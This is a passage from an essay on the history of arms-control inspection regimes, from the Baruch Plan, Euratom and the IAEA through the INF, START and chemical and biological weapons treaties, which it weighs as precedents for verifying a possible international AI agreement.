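A better negotiator would probably not have succeeded. In August 1945, before there was any plan to reject, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Holloway warns that the cables about inspection do not show that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable, as he also wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin well understood that Truman would not give up his.

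Gromyko was largely right about Washington. By mid-1946, Zaidi and Dafoe find, the American government had lost whatever hope it had in international control and, like the Soviet government, was negotiating for propaganda. The United States had demobilised most of its army and was counting on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Many officials also thought the American monopoly would last for years, and people in Washington joked about the Soviets' technical backwardness.

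The Soviet Union would have had good reasons to refuse even if it had wanted an agreement. Wallace told Truman that it had two things to bargain with, because the Americans did not know how far Soviet research had got or how much uranium the country had. Under the plan, it would have had to reveal both at the start, while the United States went on making bombs. A survey would also have shown the Americans where to attack. Fear of an attack was reasonable, since several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. In 1949, one American military analyst proposed telling Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

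Moscow also doubted that an international agency would be neutral, because the United States and its allies had a comfortable majority in the United Nations. Skobeltsyn expected the control agency to be "in reality, probably… American". Soviet officials therefore wanted the veto to cover atomic matters, since it was the only protection the UN Charter offered a country that usually lost the vote.

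The transparency-security trade-off affected the Americans too, though less severely. The United States still had fewer than twenty bombs in 1947, a secret that inspectors would have discovered.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, and clearer policymaking would probably not have changed the result. They can imagine success only if history had been very different, for instance if Stalin had died in 1945 or if both sides had had similar arsenals. I would put more weight on similar arsenals than on Stalin's death, because a different Soviet leader would still have faced a plan in which one side had the bomb and the other had to open its territory first. The two arsenals were roughly equal when Moscow accepted foreign inspectors four decades later.

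Wu is harder on the American negotiators, faulting them for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. This criticism is fair but incomplete. The Acheson-Lilienthal report treated the timing of the steps as a matter for later negotiation that would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether it worked. The timing turned out to be a large part of why the plan was unacceptable.

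The Baruch Plan is still evidence that governments can take radical ideas seriously. Within a year of the first atomic explosion, the United States had officially proposed an international body that would own a whole industry. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was possible because the technology was so obviously disruptive and because a terrible war had just discredited ordinary politics. They found that support was shallow and many backers dropped the idea when their preferred version was rejected. They warn against a simple comparison with AI, partly because people in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to two cities.

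### Euratom: ownership without operation

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Euratom Treaty in March 1957. Article 86 makes "special fissile materials" the property of the Community. The term covers plutonium and enriched uranium but not natural uranium. A Supply Agency has the first option on nuclear material produced in the member states and the exclusive right to make contracts for supplying it.

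In practice, this ownership gives the Community few of an owner's usual rights. Article 87 gives whoever properly holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, provided they follow the treaty's rules on supply, safety and safeguards (the accounting and inspections that check what happens to nuclear material). A French power company, for example, burns Community-owned fuel in a reactor the Community doesn't own. The Authority proposed in 1946 would have run the dangerous plants and learned what was happening in them from its own engineers. Euratom has to send inspectors into plants that other people run, which is close to the arrangement the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants thought would fail.

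Euratom's inspectors have strong powers. Article 81 gives them access "at all times" to all places and data, and to everyone whose job involves the safeguarded material, as far as their work requires. The host government may send officials along, but they must not cause delay. If someone refuses entry, Euratom can go to court, whereas the Allies in Germany had to threaten an occupation. The European Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President has three days to decide. In urgent cases the Commission can order the inspection itself and get the Court's approval afterwards.

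The Commission carries out roughly a thousand inspections a year. Some of the most demanding work has been at La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain, where plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Euratom set up laboratories at both sites to analyse samples. Both countries had nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Security Council, so nobody could have forced inspectors on them without intolerable consequences.

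Euratom has also penalised companies. Article 83 allows it to issue warnings, withdraw nuclear material or put a company under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 it put a fuel manufacturer at Lingen in West Germany under administration for sending enriched uranium to the United States by mistake. In 2004 the Commission ordered Britain to produce a plan for an old storage pond at Sellafield, where radiation and murky water prevented inspectors from checking the contents properly. Because these were failures of bookkeeping and maintenance, not attempts to build a bomb, they do not show how Euratom would cope with a government determined to cheat.

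The treaty permits military use, so a government can build a bomb without breaking it. Article 84 exempts material intended for defence from safeguards once it is being specially processed for that purpose or is in a military establishment. Euratom owns only material under safeguards, so it doesn't own the plutonium in a French warhead. Even at civil plants, the inspectors' task under Article 77 is to make sure that nobody diverts material from the use its holder has declared. In 2005, in a dispute over a small reactor that the Royal Navy had used for training in Greenwich, the Court of Justice ruled that the treaty does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy at all.

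Jean Monnet, the French official who did most to promote Euratom, had wanted it to be exclusively peaceful, but the French government would not join unless it could keep the option of building a bomb. France tested one in February 1960, two years after Euratom started work.

### What the nuclear powers show the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency, also founded in 1957, is the much weaker global successor to the Baruch Plan. It grew out of a December 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower suggested that governments contribute some of their uranium to a common bank for peaceful use. The bank remained small, and the Agency came mainly to promote and inspect nuclear programmes that belong to others.

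The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish anyone. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 countries, 13 of which have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The board can refer a violation to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish still applies.

During the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, West Germany and Japan objected that inspecting only countries without nuclear weapons would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. President Johnson tried to reassure them in December 1967 by offering to open American nuclear facilities to inspection too, except those with direct significance for national security. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states made agreements of this kind: Britain in 1978, the United States in 1980, France in 1981, the Soviet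 Union in 1985 and China in 1989.

These "voluntary offers" are narrow. The government lists the eligible facilities and can remove them again. The Agency then picks a few to inspect. It has little reason to pick many, because its budget is limited and showing that a country with thousands of warheads hasn't diverted fuel from a power station does not prove very much. The inspections give the Agency experience with advanced plants and make the system look less unfair. The United States, Russia and China have all agreed to let international inspectors into nuclear facilities, but only ones they chose to offer.

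Euratom goes much further in France, and went further in Britain, because its safeguards cover all civil nuclear material by law. The government cannot exclude a civil plant from them, and the operator must declare the plant's basic technical characteristics and keep records for the inspectors.

### Why Europe accepted it

Euratom's members were allies or close partners, and none was preparing to fight another. They also wanted things they could not easily get alone in the 1950s, particularly American enriched uranium and a way to share the costs of a new industry. France also wanted to watch West Germany, which had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and common inspections allowed this without treating West Germany as a defeated enemy again. France had to accept the same inspectors in its own civil plants, but not in its weapons programme.

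The Soviet Union had no comparable reasons in 1946. The Baruch Plan would have required it to admit inspectors from an organisation that its main rival dominated, and to let them see what it most wanted to hide. The two cases are therefore compatible with the rather pessimistic view that great powers accept intrusive monitoring only from friends, and only for things they are not competing over. But they rule out the view that no great power will let outsiders inspect an industry it considers important, since France accepts Euratom's inspections and gets most of its electricity from nuclear power.

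Anyone who wants to copy the Acheson-Lilienthal report for AI would be relying on an idea that has never had a real test, because no great power has yet handed over its nuclear plants to an international body. Euratom took legal title to fissile material, but it left the plants to their operators and stayed out of the military sphere.

Britain joined Euratom in 1973 and left in 2020 as part of its departure from the European Union, not because of a dispute over inspections. It replaced Euratom's safeguards with a domestic system and made a new voluntary agreement with the IAEA. A nuclear-armed state thus accepted Euratom's inspectors for 47 years and left without facing an ultimatum, which is strong evidence that it had consented to the inspections.

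## American and Soviet inspectors at each other's missile sites

From July 1988 to March 2020, with one gap of over a year, American and Soviet (later Russian) officers inspected each other's missile bases. When the inspections began, the two countries had been adversaries for forty years, and neither had lost a war or received an ultimatum. Proposals for inspections had failed for more than thirty years before that. This is the closest precedent for what an AI agreement between the United States and China would need.

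### Three decades of refusal

After the Baruch Plan failed, the United States made its next big offer at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. Under the proposal, which became known as Open Skies, Eisenhower suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph them. On the same day the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, repeated a Soviet proposal to put control posts at large ports and railway junctions, according to an online chronology by ICAAD, a human-rights organisation. Aerial photographs would have been worth much more to Washington than to Moscow, because the Soviet Union was closed and the United States was open. The UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 in December to give both plans priority, but Bulganin turned down aerial inspection again in February 1956, according to the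 same chronology. That summer the United States began photographing the Soviet Union from U-2 aircraft without permission.

The two sides came closer in the talks on a nuclear test ban. In August 1960, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted 20. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". According to the American negotiator's account in the State Department's *171. Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, a Soviet deputy foreign minister asked in October 1962 whether two or three visits by invitation would be enough. By February 1963 Washington had lowered its demand to seven.

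The two sides had narrowed their gap from seventeen inspection visits to four or five before the Soviet Union withdrew its offer. The State Department's *338. Editorial Note* records that on 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators he would not permit any inspection. They saw no point in arguing and settled for a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

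The arms limits of the 1970s avoided the problem in much the same way. The two governments checked them with satellites and, Baker adds, presumably spies. Negotiators mostly limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos and submarines, and left out the rest, such as missiles in storage.

### The Soviet Union says yes

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, gave up the old position in stages. In September 1986 the Soviet Union signed the Stockholm Document, an agreement among 35 countries that let four-person teams of officers inspect large military exercises. The host had no right to refuse. This was a small concession, as Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official American history, counts only five such inspections in 1987.

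At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union agreed in principle to intrusive inspection of missiles too. The United States presented a draft treaty with a comprehensive inspection system in March 1987. By July, the Soviet Union had accepted much of that system in principle, including data exchanges and on-site inspectors, according to a treaty history from the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

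In its March draft, the United States had demanded access to suspicious sites anywhere in the other country. As long as Moscow refused, American officials had little need to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in America. Once the Soviet Union seemed willing, American intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers began to worry about Soviet officers inspecting their own buildings, and some European allies had similar concerns. The United States dropped the demand in August, and the final treaty allowed inspections only at sites on an agreed list.

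The Pentagon set up the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to inspect Soviet sites and to escort Soviet inspectors around American ones. One of its three deputy directors handled counterintelligence and was chosen by the director of the FBI.

### Lists, visits and explosions

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

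First, each side gave the other a list of these missiles and their launchers, with their locations and the standard dimensions and weight of each type. A team from each country then measured samples of the other's missiles and equipment. The Americans picked their Soviet samples at random. After that, an inspector with a tape measure could check any missile against dimensions both sides had confirmed.

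Baseline inspections, which checked whether the lists were accurate, began on 1 July 1988 and lasted 60 days. American teams made 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, according to a chapter of Harahan's history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Soviet teams made 31 inspections in the United States and Western Europe. Together they recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items.

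A team of up to ten inspectors landed at an agreed airport and had 24 hours to name the site it wanted to inspect. The hosts then had nine hours to take the team there, and the inspection could last another 24. In nine hours the hosts could tidy up the site, but they probably could not move a missile base without being detected by satellite.

The treaty gave the two sides 18 months to destroy their shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy the rest. Each side could destroy up to 100 by launching them, and crews blew up, burned or crushed the others while foreign inspectors watched. General Roland Lajoie, the agency's first director, led one inspection team to a test range near Volgograd. In *The INF Treaty*, he describes how the hosts opened both ends of the missile's canister so that the Americans could measure the contents and check that the missile about to be destroyed was a real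 SS-20. An American interpreter remembered that some Soviet soldiers were sad to destroy equipment they had looked after for so long.

By May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Inspectors also made "close-out" visits to confirm that each base or depot had stopped all work with the banned missiles.

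Both sides could come back at short notice to check that nothing had restarted. Each could make 20 of these visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, 185 in total. Both used their full quota in the first three years.

### Telling a banned missile from a permitted one

The hardest problem was telling two Soviet missiles apart. The treaty banned the SS-20, which had two stages and three warheads, but permitted the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with three stages and one warhead. The two had similar first stages and travelled in sealed canisters of similar size and weight. The Soviet Union was still assembling SS-25s at Votkinsk, where it had assembled the SS-20, and it planned to convert some SS-20 bases to hold SS-25s. The Americans feared that the Soviets might hide an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. But the SS-25 was one of the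 newest Soviet missiles, and the Soviets did not want to open every canister for American inspectors.

The negotiators looked for differences between missiles that inspectors could measure from outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* reports that at the factory they used the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. The American inspectors could not enter the plant, but every railcar big enough and heavy enough to carry a banned missile had to stop at their post by the gate. They could weigh it, measure it and X-ray it to see the length and diameter of the missile inside. Soviet negotiators had suggested using sensors in this way.

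The Americans could also choose eight missiles a year and look inside their canisters. If, to use invented numbers, the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year and eight were disguised SS-20s, eight random openings would find at least one of them about 59% of the time. That is a fairly good deterrent given that nine-tenths of the canisters stay shut, but without the X-rays it would hardly prove compliance.

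At the missile bases, inspectors told SS-20s from SS-25s by the number of warheads. Nuclear warheads emit neutrons, so a canister holding three gives a different reading from one holding a single warhead. In the summer of 1989, an American team took reference measurements at an SS-20 base and an SS-25 base while Soviet escorts confirmed the results. On later visits, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains, inspectors held their detector outside each canister and compared the reading with the reference. The missile counted as permitted if the two differed by 50% or less; otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could then pick one canister at random and have it opened.

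The 50% margin was enough because the detector only had to distinguish one warhead from three. It did not need to reveal how the warhead worked. The escorts watched every measurement, and both sides recorded the data.

### Life at the two factories

Soviet inspectors had a much simpler job at Magna, Utah. The Hercules plant there had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile but had stopped in June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left every week. The inspectors watched them leave and used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check any cargo large enough to be a Pershing stage. They can't have expected to find much. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the United States had opened the plant for reciprocity, and it became the first American defence plant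 under continuous Soviet inspection.

Reciprocity also affected how each side behaved. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, so the American commanders flew to Magna to see it for themselves. The Soviet inspectors there spoke at local clubs and were popular guests at sports events, though they could not visit private homes. The thirty Americans at Votkinsk lived on about two and a half acres. A nurse who worked at Votkinsk wrote that the Americans had to request outings a day ahead and that the Soviet side refused about half the requests.

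The most serious dispute was over the X-ray machine, CargoScan, which was still not in use in early 1990. Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to the storage of its tapes. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and they would not let the Americans scan it. It sat in a shed in the American compound for more than a week while the two governments argued. On 9 March, after opening the canister at the Americans' request, the Soviet side took the railcar away unscanned and sent out two more missiles that the Americans could measure only by hand. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the plant and agreed on some changes to the procedures, according to the Federation of American Scientists version of the history. By the end of the month the machine was working.

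The inspections survived this partly because the inspectors had other ways to check a missile while the diplomats talked. The treaty had also created a joint body, the Special Verification Commission, to settle such problems. It met 26 times in thirteen years, and the two sides amended the detailed inspection rules 16 times.

### The record of the INF inspections

The United States made 540 inspections over the thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and its successor states made 311, according to Ambassador Steven Steiner in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The State Department fact sheet gives 851 and 540, apparently because someone mistook the combined total for the American one. Inspections continued without interruption through the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 and the collapse of the Soviet state that December,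 according to *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997).

Harahan and Willford both wrote for the agency that did the inspecting, so their praise of its professionalism deserves slightly less weight. Baker, an outsider, reaches a similar conclusion, finding that the strongest nuclear inspection systems, including this one, had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations.

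This record can include only cheating that someone discovered. It also looks less perfect after 1990, when East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet Union had transferred them and left them off its list, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. American inspectors had been working in East Germany since 1988, but they could visit only declared sites. The right to inspect any site, which Washington had given up in 1987, might have helped them find the missiles.

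The thirteen-year period for INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001, but the ban on the missiles remained. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a forbidden cruise missile. The charge rested on American intelligence because there were no longer any inspectors, and Russia denied it. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, and it lapsed on 2 August 2019, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records.

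### START I: inspecting the weapons that mattered most

START I, which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, covered intercontinental missiles, which the INF Treaty had not, as well as submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. Each country relied on these weapons to deter a nuclear attack. The treaty required both sides to reduce them but let each keep up to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules.

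Steiner said the START inspections were largely based on the INF ones. Baker sees a general pattern in which all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, as when Washington and Moscow tried out inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range missiles.

From December 1994, START I allowed each side up to 15 inspections a year to check the declared numbers of missiles and bombers, and up to 10 to check how many warheads a missile carried. It also allowed several other kinds of visit. The hosts kept some control over what inspectors learned. They could cover the warheads with cloth or a hard shell, so that inspectors counted the shapes underneath. According to the treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists website, a member of the host's escort chose the points at which inspectors could measure a missile.

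The Americans stayed on at Votkinsk after INF monitoring ended because START I provided for monitoring there too, as The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* notes. They left when START I expired in December 2009, after more than 21 years. The thirteen years usually given for their stay cover only the INF part.

START I therefore weakens the claim that no great power has accepted intrusive monitoring of something vital, because two of them accepted it for fifteen years. Inspectors checked how many weapons each side had, but neither side had to show the other how its weapons worked, and neither gave up its ability to destroy the other.

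### New START and the end of inspections

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It allowed 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots and test ranges. It did not include permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, which Russia had refused to continue, so access had become less intrusive well before it stopped.

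The two countries made 328 inspections between them before pausing them in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty by five years, but the inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from making equivalent visits. On 21 February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said it was absurd to let the Americans inspect Russian nuclear bases while the West was helping Ukraine to attack them. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States stopped supplying some of the data the treaty required.

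The breakdown in 2023 was more damaging than the 1990 dispute at Votkinsk, because Russia no longer wanted the inspections enough to keep them separate from a war. The Votkinsk dispute was about a machine, and experts could fix it.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and its terms did not permit another extension. It is unclear whether anything replaced it. Lewis and Stein (2026), in the arms-control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says there has been no treaty, informal arrangement or negotiation since the expiry. It adds that Putin had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but that Washington did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was expanding its own.

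On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that the statement also had no timetable, and that Putin said it set no ambitious goals. No treaty now gives American or Russian inspectors access to the other country's nuclear forces.

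### What the inspectors never saw

The inspectors mostly counted missiles, launchers and bombers, though they are sometimes described as counting warheads by hand, as in the AI Frontiers commentary. The INF Treaty did not require either side to destroy warheads, and both could reuse the ones they removed on other weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Neutron measurements were the only part of the treaty's verification that dealt with nuclear components, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories. Under New START, inspectors used radiation detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear, according to Sandia, which built the American equipment. They had no method for confirming that an object was a warhead, and the treaty did not cover warheads in storage.

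The inspectors did not monitor research either. The INF Treaty banned producing and flight-testing certain missiles, but engineers could still design them. Foreign monitors perhaps came closest to weapons research at the American nuclear test site, where, by Willford's account, teams from Moscow monitored one explosion in 1991 and another in 1992. The treaty they worked under limited the size of explosions, not the design of the weapons.

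The precedent is therefore much better for a limit on the number of chips in a data centre than for inspection of a whole lab. Inspecting a whole lab would be more like letting Soviet officers into the laboratories that designed American warheads, which no treaty came close to allowing.

China was never a party to any of these agreements, so it has no experience of letting American inspectors into its missile bases or sending its own to American ones. China last met the United States on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and the Arms Control Association reports that Beijing declined to follow up because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that China would stop building nuclear weapons only if the United States cut its own arsenal by 2,000, which he called "a hard thing for me to do". China has traditionally refused to negotiate limits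 until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. In his statement at Shenzhen, Xi neither repeated that condition nor offered talks on limits.

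## Chemical and biological weapons: inspecting civilian industry

China never joined the missile treaties, but like Russia and the United States, it belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention and regularly receives international inspectors. Many of the sites they visit are ordinary chemical plants, which pose a different problem from Votkinsk, a state arms factory. A chemical company may make the same substance for ink that an army needs for mustard gas, and a vaccine maker uses the same fermenters as a biological weapons programme. Many of these firms are private, like the leading AI companies, and nearly all of them have done nothing wrong and have trade secrets to protect.

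Governments found a workable way to inspect the chemical industry. They tried to do the same for biology and failed.

### Declarations and routine inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 members. It bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone means to harm people with it. Inspectors cannot measure intent, so the negotiators added three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that inspectors can look for.

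Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A country may keep at most a tonne of them, for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited civilian uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, including phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals and might be able to switch to more dangerous ones.

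Each member government must declare its relevant chemicals and facilities every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). OPCW inspectors then visit some of the plants to check the declarations. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative. It counts more than 5,500 inspections of all kinds in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014. By then, inspectors had visited more than 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 declared industrial sites.

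The OPCW (2026) reports that inspectors made 200 industry visits in 39 countries in 2025. Of these, 11 were to Schedule 1 facilities and 49 to Schedule 2 facilities, while 130 were to plants in the fourth category. The organisation plans 210 visits for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but warned in March that rising travel costs and worsening security might prevent it from finishing the 2026 programme. If there are still about 5,000 declared sites, the 2025 rate amounts to an average of one visit per site every 25 years. Inspectors go much more often to plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals.

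The main weakness is that routine inspections cover only the sites that governments declare. Syria declared 26 sites after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. In January 2026 a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 other sites may have been involved in its weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. The OPCW had suspected for years that the old government was lying, but it gained free access to undeclared sites only after that government fell.

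### The American and Russian stockpiles

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000, together most of the world's declared total. Both countries missed the Convention's final deadline of April 2012. Russia finished destroying its stockpile in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky. While the destruction plants were operating, OPCW inspectors stayed on site around the clock.

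Inspections continued afterwards. Inspectors made their last visit to Blue Grass in October 2025 to check the disposal of leftover weapons parts, and over the following months they inspected a former weapons factory in Russia that now does permitted work. They also made seven visits to China, where Japan is digging up and destroying chemical weapons that its army abandoned. By the end of January 2026, Japan had reported destroying 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items. China has good reason to welcome these inspections because they check Japan's compliance.

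Two great powers thus gave up an entire class of weapons under international inspection, which the missile treaties never achieved. But neither gave up much that it still wanted. Both had nuclear weapons, and their chemical weapons were old, dangerous to store and of doubtful use in battle. In 1985, twelve years before the Convention took effect, Congress had already ordered the American army to destroy most of its stockpile.

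Destroying the declared stockpile also did not end the use of chemical weapons. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia announced that it had destroyed its stockpile, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, blames Russian operatives. It also accuses Russia of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar agent in 2020, of very probably killing him with the toxin epibatidine in 2024, and of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Russia denies such charges. If Britain is right, Russia kept or made small amounts of poison while inspectors were certifying the destruction of its stockpile. Inspectors looking for military quantities of nerve agent would probably miss an amount just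 large enough to kill one person.

### Challenge inspections

The Convention deals with hidden sites through challenge inspections. These can cover any place on a member's territory, including private companies and military bases, and the accused country has no right to refuse.

A challenge inspection would begin with the accuser's request to the OPCW, whose 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. If it objects to the accuser's boundary around the site, it can propose another, and the two sides can argue for up to 72 hours after the inspectors arrive. Meanwhile, the inspectors watch the exits and log the vehicles that leave. The accused country must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival, and they then have up to 84 hours inside.

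The rules on managed access still apply. The host can cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers and limit the inspectors to a random selection of rooms. It then has to show some other way that what it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons.

With the shortest notice and the longest permitted delay, the accused country would have five days before inspectors entered the building. That is enough time to move documents and small amounts of material, but removing every trace of a nerve agent from a production line would be harder.

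No country has yet requested a challenge inspection. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violations without asking for one. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead.

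Governments have several reasons not to request an inspection. Naming the right building may reveal how the accuser knows what is inside. If the inspectors find nothing, they come close to clearing the accused country. The accused can also retaliate by demanding to inspect the accuser's own defence laboratories. Andersson Sundén and colleagues stress another obstacle, which is that some suspects have powerful allies.

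Accusers also have milder options. Ukraine invited the OPCW to examine samples from the battlefield, and on three visits inspectors confirmed that they contained CS, a tear gas that police may use but armies may not use as a weapon. In its November 2026 statement, Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the Convention, but it asked other members to support an OPCW investigation into who was responsible for the attacks in Ukraine and did not ask for an inspection inside Russia. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), its staff cannot start an investigation unless governments ask.

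### The American exceptions

The United States proposed very intrusive challenge inspections in 1984, when it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, and by 1991 the United States was arguing for a weaker version. American negotiators had backed away from intrusive inspections in the same way during the INF Treaty talks.

U.S. Congress (1998) went further in its law implementing the Convention. Section 307 lets the President refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The Convention contains no such exception, so a president who used this power to block a challenge inspection would be breaking the treaty, even though American law allows it.

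The same law forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory outside the United States. The Convention provides for outside laboratories because a host country's chemists might lie about the results. Under the American rule, inspectors must analyse samples on site or rely on a laboratory in the country under suspicion. If Russia or Iran copied the rule, the OPCW would face the same restriction there.

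Other provisions protect American companies. An owner can refuse entry "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then persuade a judge to issue a warrant. For a routine inspection, it needs to show little more than that the plant is on the list and that the OPCW selected it properly. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. The accuser would therefore have to supply evidence good enough for an American court, perhaps within a few days. An FBI agent accompanies every team, but officials from the environmental and workplace safety agencies are not allowed to, so companies need not fear that an inspection will lead to a pollution fine. The United States denies visas to inspectors whose leaks of trade secrets cause losses for which it is liable, and to their spouses and young children.

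The law generally lets judges issue warrants for no more than 20 routine inspections a year at the less dangerous kinds of plant. This limit is not an exception, because it comes from the Convention and applies to every member.

The law has not stopped routine inspections, which American companies have accepted for more than two decades. But it lets the President keep inspectors out in the case that matters most, when another country has evidence of a serious violation.

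### A biological weapons treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991) calls it a true disarmament treaty because it aims to eliminate the weapons, not just ban their use. The convention prohibits biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. But it has no inspectors, no list of agents and no equivalent of the OPCW. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

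The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but expanded its programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation whose institutes developed biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American and British intelligence collected a good deal of evidence over the next decade, but their leaders acted on it only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989.

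President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher confronted Gorbachev with what Pasechnik had told them. In 1990 Gorbachev invited American and British experts to see for themselves.

### The visits of 1991 to 1994

David Kelly, a British government microbiologist, took part in every visit and describes them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). Before the visits, the two sides spent months negotiating which sites the visitors would see, how long they would spend there, and which vaccinations they needed. The Soviet authorities used the time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

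In January 1991 the visitors went to four Biopreparat institutes, at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad. At Obolensk their hosts cited quarantine rules to keep them out of the plague laboratories and the aerosol test chambers. At Koltsovo technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

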